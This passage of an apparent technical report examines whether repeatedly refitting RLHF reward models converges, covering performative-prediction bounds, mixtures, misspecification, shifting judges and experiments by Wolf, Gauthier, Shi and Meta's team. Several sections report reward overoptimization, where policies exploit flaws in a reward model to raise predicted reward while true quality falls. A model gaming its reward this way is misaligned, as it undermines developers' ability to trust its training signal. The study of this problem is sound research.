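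The team trained the network in each round until the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹ between steps. They report convergence at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts, including with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The theory makes no prediction at δ = 0.1 and 0.4.

The experiment shows that retraining a nonconvex model can converge, but it is an easy test. At δ = 0.9, the bank rejects at least 90% of applicants whatever the network predicts, so the network has little influence on its own training data.

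### How large would the KL coefficient have to be?

The theorem can be applied to a linear reward head with a closed-form policy, fixed judges and exact refits. The following calculation is original to this report.

If no margin exceeds B in absolute value, the Bradley–Terry loss has curvature at least σ′(B) in the margin, so we can take γ = σ′(B). The slope is the difference between a probability and a verdict, so M is at most 1.

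The sensitivity follows from how a small change δr in the scores affects the policy. The log-probability of a response changes by (δr − E[δr])/τ, where E is the average over the policy's responses to that prompt. A data point contains two independent responses, so χ² is about 2Var(δr)/τ². The squared distance between the two reward models, averaged over the same pairs, is E[(δr(y) − δr(y′))²] = 2Var(δr). The ratio of χ² to this squared distance is 1/τ², so √ε is 1/τ and the condition becomes τ > 1/σ′(B).

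This estimate measures distance over the deployed model's own data, whereas Mofakhami and colleagues use the base distribution. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also uses the deployed model's data, which removes C and leaves the condition √ε · M/γ < 1. The function class must still be convex, and it must also be compact, which a linear head with bounded weights satisfies.

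Two corrections turn the estimate into an exact guarantee. The slope is at most σ(B) rather than 1, which makes M/γ equal to 1 + e^B. And large changes in the scores have more than a proportional effect on probabilities. With R = 2B/τ, the bound for changes of any size is

ε ≤ (1/τ²) · ((e^R − 1)/R)² · (1 + ½ sinh²(R/2)).

If the reference policy's pairs serve as the base distribution, the theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues also multiplies the contraction factor by up to e^(2B/τ). The smallest values of τ with a guarantee are then approximately:

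| Largest margin B | Strongest prediction | Local estimate | Khorsandi and colleagues | Mofakhami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 10.4 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 155 | 164 |

These thresholds don't depend on the number of features. For a head with 1,000 features, the parameter-based bound required τ to be above 4,000, so measuring predictions instead greatly lowers the required τ.

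But at these values, the reward model has little effect on the trained policy. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and the reward model assigns an 88% probability to judges preferring one of them. At τ = 10.4, the trained policy produces that response 55% of the time. With B = 5 and τ = 155, even an assigned probability of 99.3% raises the preferred response's share only to 50.8%.

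The published KL coefficients in the previous section range from 0 to 0.05. At τ = 0.05 and B = 2, the local contraction factor is about 168, and it needs to be below 1. Those coefficients come from other kinds of reward and depend on the scale of the scores, but the scores would have to shrink about 200-fold to meet that condition.

Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. Some problem satisfying all the assumptions converges no faster than the bound allows, and when the factor exceeds 1, some problem doesn't converge at all. So no proof from the same assumptions can lower the threshold. But iterated RLHF may not behave like those worst cases, so a factor of 168 doesn't imply that refitting diverges.

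### Accepting an approximately stationary point

In *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, Li and Wai drop convexity altogether and replace stability with a weaker condition. They call a model stationary performatively stable if the average gradient of its loss is zero on the data it induces, so a gradient step on those data would leave it unchanged on average. An approximate version allows the squared length of this gradient to be up to δ.

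They analyze stochastic gradient descent with a new deployment after every update. The loss has to be smooth in the parameters, and either bounded or limited in how fast it changes with the data. In the bounded case, ε is the largest change in the data's total variation distance per unit change in the parameters. With suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient over a run of T updates is at most

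a/√T + 4Kε(σ₀ + (1 + σ₁²)Kε),

where a is a constant that doesn't depend on T, K is twice the largest possible loss, and σ₀ and σ₁ describe the noise in the gradients. The guarantee has no threshold for ε, but the second term doesn't shrink with more training.

That term comes from redeployment. Each update lowers the loss on the current data, but deploying the new model changes the data, which can raise the loss again by up to Kε times the length of the update. If the developer makes many updates between deployments, the remaining error falls from order ε to order ε².

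This bound is useful when ε is small, but it doesn't guarantee a stable point. A zero gradient can occur at a saddle point or a poor local minimum, where a different reward model would fit the same data much better. The bound also applies to an average over the run, so the last model may be worse than most.

The size of the second term matters too. Take a reward model that passes a linear score through a tanh function, so that scores lie between −1 and 1, with features of length at most 1. The largest Bradley–Terry loss is then log(1 + e²), or 2.13, and the earlier bounds on the policy give ε ≤ 1/τ. Even with noiseless gradients, the second term is 72/τ². But the squared gradient of this model can never exceed 3.1, so the guarantee says nothing unless τ is above about 4.8. (This calculation is also this reference's own.)

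Li and Wai got a better result than such bounds suggest when they trained a network to recognize spam. The network had 3,421 parameters and the dataset had 4,601 emails, and simulated spammers altered their messages to lower the network's score. The squared gradient fell to near zero and depended little on how strongly the spammers reacted. Li and Wai suspect this is because of their rule for how the spammers react. In a simpler experiment with a linear model and artificial data, the squared gradient leveled off, at a higher value when the data reacted more strongly, as the theory predicts.

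### A mixture of reward models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* instead lets the developer randomize over several models. It cites a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, which are the hardest in a class that includes computing Nash equilibria in games.

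The result depends on a quantity called regret. Suppose a developer deploys models φ_1, …, φ_T and records each model's loss on the data it induced. Regret is the total of these losses minus the lowest total loss that any single model would have had on the same data. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, whatever the data are.

Let μ be the uniform mixture over φ_1, …, φ_T. If the loss is bounded and a deterministic no-regret algorithm produced the models, then on average over the samples,

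loss of μ on its own data ≤ loss of any single model on those data + Regret_T/T.

The distribution map D need not be Lipschitz, or even continuous. In each round, the algorithm chooses φ_t before it sees the new data point, so the loss on that point equals the expected loss on D(φ_t) plus an error with mean zero. These errors cancel on average, which leaves only the regret.

In the earlier example, where the outcome flips at φ = 1/2, refitting to only the newest data alternates between 0 and 1. If each refit instead uses all past outcomes, starting from φ = 1, the refits are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on. They approach 1/2, which is also the best single prediction for the outcomes, since half are zeros and half are ones.

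Refitting only to the newest data has high regret here. Every deployed model has a loss of 1, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.25. The theorem therefore doesn't cover repeated risk minimization as defined earlier.

For a convex loss, gradient descent with one update per deployment has an average regret of at most 3GW/(2√T) after T deployments, where G is the maximum length of a gradient and W is the largest distance between two allowed parameter settings. For a linear head with features and weights of length at most 1, G and W are both at most 2, so the bound is 6/√T. This bound holds for every τ, but it falls to 0.01 only after 360,000 deployments. After 15 deployments it is 1.55, more than twice the loss of a reward model that always predicts even odds (0.69). *The Stability of Online Algorithms* mentions newer work that finds stable mixtures with few deployments.

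### What it would mean to deploy a mixture

Deploying the mixture means picking one of the T saved reward models at random, training or loading its policy, and using that policy to write responses. A company could assign a policy to each conversation, but it would have to keep up to T policies available.

Averaging the scores of all the reward models would take less compute, but it produces different data, and the theorem doesn't cover a policy trained on the average. In the earlier language example with τ = 0.1, suppose one reward model scores English answers 1 point above French ones and another does the reverse. If one randomly chosen policy writes both responses in a pair, only 0.009% of the mixture's pairs contain both languages. A policy trained on the average scores has no preference between the languages, so half of its pairs contain both.

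A stable mixture guarantees that no single reward model would predict the judges' verdicts much better on the mixture's data as a whole, so the developer has little reason to replace the mixture with one model. The loop may still not have settled in the ordinary sense, because the individual reward models can disagree and users may get noticeably different answers depending on which policy they draw.

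The paper's version for data that depend on all earlier models would cover policies that continue from the previous round, and even judges whose standards change. But it gives a weaker guarantee, that no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss over the past T rounds. This doesn't ensure that deploying the same models again would produce the same data.

### No-regret guarantees for deep networks

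The worked examples in *The Stability of Online Algorithms* all use losses that are convex in the parameters or satisfy a related curvature condition. The Bradley–Terry loss meets one of these conditions for a linear head, but not for a deep network.

Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. In the example where the outcome flips at 1/2, suppose the developer can choose only φ = 0 or φ = 1. Each model has a loss of 1 when deployed, because it induces the opposite outcome, so any mixture of the two also has a loss of 1. If a mixture uses 0 with probability w, the outcome is 1 with probability w, so always predicting 0 has a loss of w and always predicting 1 has a loss of 1 − w. One of these losses is at most 1/2, so no mixture is close to stable, and no algorithm can have low regret. A nonconvex loss can cause the same problem by making every setting between two good ones bad.

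This rules out a guarantee that covers all nonconvex losses, but particular networks may still have low regret. For example, very wide networks whose parameters stay near their starting values behave almost like linear models, so results for convex losses might carry over to them. It is less clear that a language model fine-tuned into a reward model behaves this way.

A team could also measure its regret afterward. It would save the judged pairs from every round, add up each reward model's loss on the pairs it induced, and train one new reward model on all the pairs together. If the new model's total loss is not much lower than that sum, the mixture of past reward models is approximately stable, apart from sampling error, against any alternative that this training can find.

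## Can refitting settle even though the theorem's conditions fail?

The theorems so far cover any kind of change a deployed model makes to its data, as long as the change is small enough. RLHF with fixed judges is a narrower problem because the responses change but the verdict on any given pair does not. If the reward model can represent those verdicts, and the data are unlimited and cover every response, refitting settles after one round, however strongly the policy reacts.

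### One best fit for every policy

Take a single pair of responses and let P\* be the chance that a judge prefers y to y′. If the reward model predicts a chance of p, its expected loss on that pair is

−P\* log p − (1 − P\*) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = P\*. Now suppose some setting φ\* predicts P\* correctly for every pair. Then φ\* has the lowest possible loss on each pair separately, so it also has the lowest average loss for every mixture of pairs. The policy controls only the mixture, so φ\* is a best fit to the data from any policy.

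Another setting of the reward model can fit as well as the best one only if it predicts the same probabilities for every pair that occurs in the data. If every policy gives some probability to every response (full coverage), all the best fits have the same margins and train the same policy. Closed-form policies with bounded scores give some probability to every response that π_ref can generate. So with unlimited data, the refit map G sends every reward model to the same scores.

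This argument doesn't use ε, β or γ, so it holds even when τ = 0.001, where a tiny change in the scores can replace nearly all of the policy's text, and even though a deep network has an enormous number of equivalent parameter settings. The next refit is trained on entirely different responses and returns the same scores. The biased coin doesn't have this property, because the forecast changes the chance of heads itself.

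Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the way outcomes depend on them doesn't. A model is well-specified if some parameter setting matches the true dependence, and misspecified otherwise. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that for a well-specified model, ordinary maximum likelihood finds the optimal model even if the training inputs come from the wrong distribution. For a misspecified model, it finds the best fit to the training distribution, which can differ drastically from the best fit to another distribution.

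### When no setting fits everything

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama assume that the reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly. The best fit then depends on the policy that generates the data, because the fitted model is less accurate on pairs that are rare in that data. They interpret overoptimization, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, as covariate shift under misspecification.

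Their remedy is importance weighting. Instead of collecting new judgments, they refit the reward model to the original pairs and give each pair the weight

π_new(y|x) · π_new(y′|x) / (π_old(y|x) · π_old(y′|x)).

The probability of the verdict cancels from this ratio only because the judges' standards are fixed. With unlimited data and exact weights, the weighted refit gives the same reward model as refitting to new judgments of the new policy's responses. Repeating the correction therefore iterates G using a single set of labels.

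With finite data, large weights are a problem because the paper's bound on the excess loss grows in proportion to W, the largest weight. If the scores span a range of 1, W can be as large as e^(2/τ) for a closed-form policy, or about 2 × 10^17 at the paper's default coefficient, τ = 0.05. For their language models, Ackermann and colleagues use a modified ratio that can't exceed 10 and raise it to the power 0.001. No pair then counts for more than 1.0023 times its normal weight, though pairs that the new policy would almost never generate can count for noticeably less.

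The method raised win rates in the researchers' experiments. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the final summaries. With Pythia 1B, a small open language model, summaries from standard PPO training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three seeds. One corrected refit raised this to 71.4%, and two raised it to 73.6%. On a chatbot task with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, two corrected refits raised the win rate only from 66.1% to 69.5%.

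Most of the improvement may come from moving the reference policy in the KL penalty to the latest policy, which the team also does after each round. In a comparison with one seed, moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one corrected refit brought it to 68.6%. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no consistent trend, which also suggests that the weights contribute little.

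A toy experiment gives clearer support for the weighting. The responses were points in a plane, the reward network had only four hidden units, and the weights were applied at full strength. After three rounds of refitting, the policy was close to the optimum, while training against the original reward model stalled.

Ackermann and colleagues also ran one summarization experiment for longer. The win rate rose from 68.6% with one corrected refit to 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% with two, three and four. This is weak evidence of convergence, because a win rate can level off while the reward model keeps changing. They also caution that their correction doesn't guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

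### The slope of the refit map

Whether a misspecified reward model settles depends on how much its best fit moves when the policy changes. Near a stable point, calculus gives the answer. (The derivation and the examples that use it are this reference's own.)

The average gradient is zero after every exact refit:

E[∇ℓ(z; G(φ))] = 0, with z drawn from D(φ).

Change φ by a small amount δ. As before, the log-probability of each response then changes by (∇r·δ − E[∇r·δ])/τ. This new mixture of responses changes the average gradient by Cov(∇ℓ, ∇r)δ/τ. The refitted parameters also move, by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of G, its matrix of slopes. That movement changes the average gradient by HJδ, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The two changes have to cancel, so

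J = −H⁻¹ · Cov(∇ℓ, ∇r)/τ.

The covariance is over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For comparisons, ∇r stands for the sum of the two responses' score gradients, since the policy generates both.

The factor 1/τ measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the scores. The covariance measures whether that reaction raises the share of responses that pull the fit in a particular direction. H⁻¹ converts the pull into a movement of the parameters, which is large where the loss is nearly flat. The ratio εβ/γ combines the worst case of each of these effects over all models and all data, while J uses their actual values at one point and keeps track of their directions.

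A stable point attracts nearby reward models if the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. If it is above 1, almost all of them move away. The spectral radius can be below 1 even when a single refit moves the model further from the stable point. For example, if J turns an error of (a, b) into (10b, 0), one refit can multiply the error by 10, but a second refit removes it. Rescaling the parameters can change the entries of J but not its eigenvalues, so the condition doesn't depend on units.

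Gauthier and colleagues derive half of this loop by calculating how the best-fitting reward model changes with the policy's parameters. They express the result through influence functions, which measure how much the best fit changes when one data point is given slightly more weight. Their Jacobian averages these influences, weighted by how the policy's parameters affect the probability of each response. They use it to correct policy training, not to test whether refitting converges. Multiplying this Jacobian by the rate at which the closed-form policy changes with φ gives J.

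When the reward model fits exactly, J is zero. The gradient on a pair, averaged over the judges' possible verdicts, is (P_φ − P\*)∇m. An exact fit makes this zero for every pair, so its covariance with any other quantity is also zero. Changing the mixture of pairs then does not shift the fit, even if τ is tiny.

A nearly exact fit can also be enough. For a linear head, let e be the largest error in a predicted chance at the stable point, and let B be the largest margin. The curvature in the margin is at least σ′(B). Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as Mofakhami and colleagues do in their proof shows that each refit multiplies a small difference in margins by at most e/(τσ′(B)). Refitting therefore converges locally if e is below τσ′(B), which gives these limits in percentage points:

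| KL coefficient τ | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.066 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.033 |

The earlier factor of 168 at τ = 0.05 and B = 2 allowed for errors of up to 88 percentage points. If every error is below half a point, the factor drops below 1. This is a demanding standard, since a prediction of 60% for a pair on which judges split 61 to 39 would fail it.

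### A reward model with a missing feature

In an example with one parameter, refitting can either settle or fail to settle. Let each response be a number y with true utility y − y²/2, which peaks at y = 1. The reward model is w·y, so its score can only always rise or always fall as y increases. The reference policy is N(0, 1), so the trained policy is N(m, 1) with m = w/τ. To keep the algebra short, judges report each response's utility directly, and each refit minimizes the squared error.

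The best weight is E[y · utility]/E[y²]. Substituting the moments of the normal distribution gives

next w = 1 − ½(m + 2m/(m² + 1)).

A higher w moves the policy toward or past the peak, where the best straight line is less steep or slopes downward. The next w is therefore lower, so the refits alternate above and below the stable point. Starting from w = 1, they are:

| Refit | τ = 2 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
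| 1 | 0.35 | −0.59 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −1.93 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 3.62 |

At τ = 2 the weights approach 0.585. This is consistent with the Jacobian formula, since at that point H is 1.085 and the covariance is 1.385, which gives a slope of −1.385/(1.085 × 2), or −0.64. At τ = 0.4 the slope at the stable point, 0.246, is −2.07, and refits starting from 1 move further and further away. The stable point attracts the refits only when τ is above about 1.12.

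At τ = 2, refitting converges from any starting w because the slope of the refit map never exceeds 0.75 in absolute value, which makes the map a contraction. Yet the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't apply. The curvature of the loss at a data point is y², which is zero at y = 0, so the loss isn't strongly convex at every point. The average loss is strongly convex, since its curvature is at least 1. But the gradient's rate of change also increases without limit as y grows, so no finite β exists. Even if responses were restricted to between −3 and 3, β would be at least 16, and with ε = 0.5 and γ = 1 the factor εβ/γ would be at least 8.

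Adding a second feature makes the reward model w₁y + w₂y². With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −½, it matches the utility of every response. The first refit finds these weights at both τ = 2 and τ = 0.4, and later refits leave them unchanged. The extra parameter makes the diverging loop settle immediately, although the policy still reacts just as strongly to a change in w₁. Averaging each new weight with the old one would also stop the divergence, but it wouldn't remove the reward model's error.

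Refitting a reward model that is too simple can converge without overshooting. Gauthier and colleagues prove convergence for a linear reward model whose true target is a bell-shaped peak. In each round, the policy gives the single best response under a quadratic cost, and the reward model takes one small gradient step on that response. The weights stay on the line through their starting point, and from a small enough start they grow steadily toward a limit. The proof holds even without weight decay, when the loss on that one response is flat in every direction except one. But the limit depends on the direction of the initial weights, so refitting from different starts can produce different reward models.

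### Capacity, sample size and coverage

Limited capacity causes the divergence in the one-parameter example, and Gauthier and colleagues found that larger reward networks did better in their simulations. But a larger network helps only if some assignment of scores fits the judges' preferences. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time. Any reward model that gives each response one score gets at least one of these probabilities wrong, whatever its size.

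If the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, equal scores are a stable point. But if A becomes more common, the next refit gives C the highest score, because C usually beats A. The policy then writes more of C, so the following refit favors B. The nonzero eigenvalues of J have absolute value 0.58/τ, so refitting returns to equal scores after a small change only if τ is above 0.58. With a smaller τ, the refits move away from equal scores, even though the judges' standards are fixed and even with unlimited data.

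Finite samples cause trouble even when the reward model can represent the judges. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of well-specified problems, the prediction error on new data shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training points, and the Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how much one data point from the old and the new distribution reveals about the parameters. For the Bradley–Terry loss at the true parameters, the Fisher information is the Hessian H. Nearly flat directions under the old policy therefore slow the fit down.

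In the earlier language example, with English 1 point ahead and τ = 0.1, only 0.009% of the policy's pairs are mixed. Suppose half of the next policy's pairs would be mixed. The trace is then about 5,500, so it takes about 5,500 times as many comparisons from the old policy to get the same accuracy as from the next one.

Random error alone can also make mixed pairs scarce when τ is small. Suppose judges have no preference between the languages and a team collects 1,000 pairs, half of them mixed. The estimated lead of one language over the other will typically be off by about 0.09. At τ = 1 this barely matters, because the next policy still writes about 52% of its answers in the favored language. At τ = 0.01, the same error makes the next policy write only about one answer in 8,000 in the other language. The next 1,000 pairs will then probably include no mixed pair, and without one, refitting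 can't correct the error.

Coverage can also fail because of a deliberate choice of sampling method. In their language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues sample each token only from the most likely candidates that together hold 90% of the probability. This is a common way to avoid odd text, but it can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. The scores of those responses then depend on how the reward model generalizes and where each refit starts.

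Suppose this kind of sampling removes French answers whenever their score is low. If each refit starts from the previous reward model, the low score can persist without new evidence, and the loop settles whether or not the score is right. If each refit instead starts from a checkpoint that rates French highly, and judges dislike the French answers, the policy can alternate between writing French and dropping it. The judges' preferences are the same in both cases, and the reward model can represent them.

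### Judges whose standards shift

If judges change their verdicts on the same pair, unlimited data and a perfect fit no longer guarantee convergence. An exact refit then matches the judges' current preferences, so the reward model converges only if those preferences do.

In the earlier Gaussian case, the reward is w·y and the average response is w/τ. Suppose reading these responses changes the weight that judges place on y to a + kw/τ, where a is the weight they would give without the policy's influence and k measures how far exposure shifts it. An exact refit sets w to this new weight, so each round multiplies differences in w by k/τ. Refitting converges if k lies between −τ and τ. With τ = 1 and k = 0.1, the factor is 0.1 and the influence is minor. With the same judges and τ = 0.05, the factor is 2 and the weights grow without limit.

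Slower changes in taste can make this instability harder to notice, but they don't remove it. Suppose judges move only 1% of the way to their new taste in each round. With k/τ = 2, the distance from the stable point grows by 1% per round instead of doubling. After 15 rounds it has grown by 16%, which a team could easily mistake for noise.

Wei and colleagues study shifting tastes in a related loop without a reward model. Developers retrain a generative model on the outputs that users pick, and the users' tastes move toward the average features of the new model's output. When the picks are the only training data, each possible output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and the users' tastes match it. If an output's features differ from those of all the others, and it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' tastes, the loop converges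 to that output's equilibrium. Which equilibrium the loop reaches therefore depends on where it starts.

Mixing in enough data from a fixed source changes this result. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop then has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. But their bounds can require a very large amount of fixed data. When users choose as sharply as in the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the bound on how strongly the picks depend on the model is about 139. For users with fixed tastes, a contraction argument based on that bound works only when the picks make up less than 1/139 of the training data. The bound covers the worst case, so a much larger share of picks might work in practice.

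The direction of the shift is an assumption in this model. Wei and colleagues motivate this assumption with studies of people who write with AI assistants, including one in which a biased assistant shifted users' opinions on the topic. Paid annotators who compare finished answers may react differently. They could come to expect a style (positive k) or tire of it (negative k).

Developers can measure changes in annotators' standards by mixing old pairs, without their original verdicts, into new batches. If annotators reverse their own verdicts more often after several months than within a week, their standards have probably shifted.

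## What have experiments with repeated refitting found?

Researchers who refit reward models repeatedly have mostly measured whether the policy's answers improve from round to round. Improvement doesn't establish convergence, because answers can get better while the reward model keeps changing. The reward model can also settle when the answers are poor. No published study of RLHF appears to report how much the reward model changes from one round to the next, so the evidence on convergence is indirect.

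Most of the experimental evidence comes from five loops. Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Gauthier and colleagues ran one loop without text and one with a small language model, and Nie and colleagues describe Meta's production loop. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, updated the policy and the reward model in turn without a judge.

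| Loop | Rounds | Policy | Reward model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 4 | 410 million parameters | 70 or 160 million parameters | Frozen reward model, 7 billion parameters |
| Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | 4,000 | A point in ten dimensions | 1,441 parameters | A formula |
| Gauthier and colleagues, text | 500 | 1 billion parameters | Last layer of a small text model | Frozen language model, 1 billion parameters |
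| Nie and colleagues | 15 versions | 70 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Human annotators |
| Shi and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | None: the newer policy's answer counts as better |

### Gains over the first few rounds

Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 training steps, using the gold model that labelled the training pairs. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score at that divergence.

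This held whether the team trained the reward model on all pairs so far, a sample of constant size, or only the newest pairs. Keeping all pairs worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Extra data can't fully explain the improvement, because the other two methods also beat the first round with no more pairs than it had. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method.

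The version closest to the refit map G uses only the newest pairs and the newest reward model, and restarts the policy each time. The team ran it with four random seeds instead of eight because of limited computing power. It improved too, but the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score closed more slowly than when the team kept all pairs.

These improvements came with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. At that value, the earlier bound Δ/(2τ) is informative only for reward models whose scores differ by less than 0.0002 on every response. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't guarantee convergence here.

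They also rescaled each reward model's scores and the gold model's scores to the same mean and spread, then compared the two distributions. The difference was small while the policy's answers resembled the reward model's training data, and it grew as the policy moved further away, fastest in the first round.

Two reward models within distance d of a fixed judge are within 2d of each other, so comparing models with the judge could in principle provide evidence of convergence. But this comparison uses only the distribution of scores, not which response received which score. If the gold scores are symmetric around their mean, a reward model that reflected every score around that mean would match the gold distribution and still get every ranking wrong.

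Shi and colleagues found larger gains with larger models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses ranked by the reward model, then refitted the reward model to pairs with one response from the updated policy and one from the previous policy. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own, adjusting for length. The policy's win rate rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after one update and to 54.1% after the second, which used the refitted reward model. Three updates with the original reward model raised it to only 47.2%.

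In a longer run of four iterations, the win rate rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, before falling to 40.3%. Someone who saw only the first three results, with gains of 6.3 and then 3.9 points, might have expected the win rate to level off.

The labelling rule also makes it hard for this loop to converge to a useful reward model. The same text can win when the newer policy generates it and lose when the older one does. If the policy stopped changing, both responses in a pair would come from the same distribution, so the label would be random. The reward model that best fits such pairs gives every response the same score. To limit this problem, Shi and colleagues add pairs ranked by the original reward model and stop the loop when the new policy beats its predecessor in fewer than 60% of comparisons.

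The accompanying convergence proof assumes exact optimization and unbiased labels, and its conclusion is that expected reward never falls. A rising expected reward doesn't mean that the reward model is settling, because adding 1 to every score raises expected reward by 1 without changing any ranking.

### Recovering from a bad round

The starting point of each round had a large effect in experiments by Wolf and colleagues. When every round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, as its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same method of sampling pairs, policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every time.

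A third option was to start from a blend of earlier weights. This gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most strongly didn't recover. Later results therefore depended on the loop's history as well as the current reward model, which is the situation Brown and colleagues' theory of stateful data describes.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, as the policy's responses became less varied. Training such a policy on a new reward model may hardly change it, so its output can stabilize even though its answers are bad and the reward model is still wrong about responses the policy no longer produces.

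Meta's loop recovered from a bad version. Nie and colleagues tested each release on randomly chosen users for seven days, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which lowered engagement by 2.9% among people who used the characters. Meta's reward model rated version 12's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic.

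The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. It capped future reward-model win rates at 65%, with a target of 60%, and the next three versions improved engagement again.

Like the restarted policies in the AlpacaFarm experiments, Meta's chat models are trained from a fixed checkpoint, Llama 3.1 70B. But Meta's team also intervened. For example, when emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. Nie and colleagues call the overall process "fundamentally stable and convergent", but their evidence shows that developers noticed problems and fixed them within a few versions, not that refitting alone would have corrected them.

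### Capacity and old data

The simulation in which Gauthier and colleagues checked the Hessian runs for 4,000 rounds, which makes it much longer than the experiments with text. The policy chooses points, and the true utility function over them has a single bell-shaped peak. In each round, the policy takes 15 gradient steps toward a higher predicted reward and supplies five new points. The reward model then trains briefly on the 50 most recent points.

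With two hidden layers of 32 units, the reward model led the policy toward the peak at first, but the policy then drifted away and ended far from it. The team repeated the run with five random seeds. Increasing both layers to 256 units, which raised the parameter count from 1,441 to about 69,000, largely eliminated the problem.

The amount of old data also mattered. Keeping the last 1, 50 or 500 points did not reliably help the small network, but keeping all of them, about 20,000 by the end, brought the policy close to the peak.

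Both results fit the earlier argument about misspecified reward models, since a larger network can represent the peak more accurately. The full history includes points from every region the policy has visited. A buffer of 500 points covers only the last 100 rounds. The policy samples close to its current position, so those points may be too similar to add much information.

Wolf and colleagues found a similar benefit from larger reward models in text. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging successive models did not do as well as keeping all the pairs. With 160 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or using their lowest score did nearly as well by the fourth round.

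In another simulation, Gauthier and colleagues used a linear reward model that could not represent the peak. Only 3 of the 50 dimensions affected true utility. Over 300 rounds, the policy increasingly used the other 47 dimensions to raise its predicted reward, and true utility fell.

These simulations show where the policy ended up, but not that it reached a stable point. In the neural-network runs, the policy's learning rate fell from 0.05 to 0.001 and its exploration noise from 0.1 to 0.001, so the policy would have slowed down whether or not a stable point existed. In the Hessian check, the reward model was never at a minimum of its loss, so it was not exactly stable at any checkpoint.

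Utility can also hide movement. When the team projected the policy's path onto two dimensions, it appeared to oscillate, but true utility did not.

### Refitting while the policy trains

Gauthier and colleagues also ran 500 rounds with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each round, the policy writes eight answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy is trained to make the highest-scoring answer more likely. A frozen copy of the same Llama model compares that answer with one of its own, and the result is used to update the reward model's last layer.

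The reward model changed less than the number of rounds suggests. The team combined gradients from four rounds before each update, so there were only 125 updates. The learning rate was 0.00005, and an Adam-type optimizer usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. Each weight in the last layer could therefore move by only about 0.006 over the whole run.

The experiment compared standard refitting with two versions of a correction that accounts for how the policy's answers will affect the next reward model. After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The version that used the judge's true preferences when selecting answers won 440 comparisons against standard refitting, lost 256 and tied 121, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. The version that did not need those preferences won 242, lost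 201 and tied 374, a win rate of 54.6%. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rates to 61.3% and 52.5%.

The 63.2% result used information that a developer wouldn't have, and both results come from one training seed. The reported p-values, 1.5 × 10⁻¹² and 0.029, account for variation between questions but not between training runs. The comparisons are only between trained policies, so they don't show whether standard refitting made the original Llama model better or worse.

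The judge is a weak substitute for a person. It rates an answer by the probability it assigns to the words, so it gives higher scores to text that it would be likely to generate. The policy starts as a copy of the same model, and its answers during training are at most 32 tokens long. The judge does not directly reward what the truthfulness test measures.

The practical version of this pipeline's correction uses the change in the preference margin between two successive reward models, which is close to the missing measurement. Gauthier and colleagues report that this change correctly indicated whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident in about 93% of cases. Plotting the size of this change over the 500 rounds would help show whether the reward model was settling.

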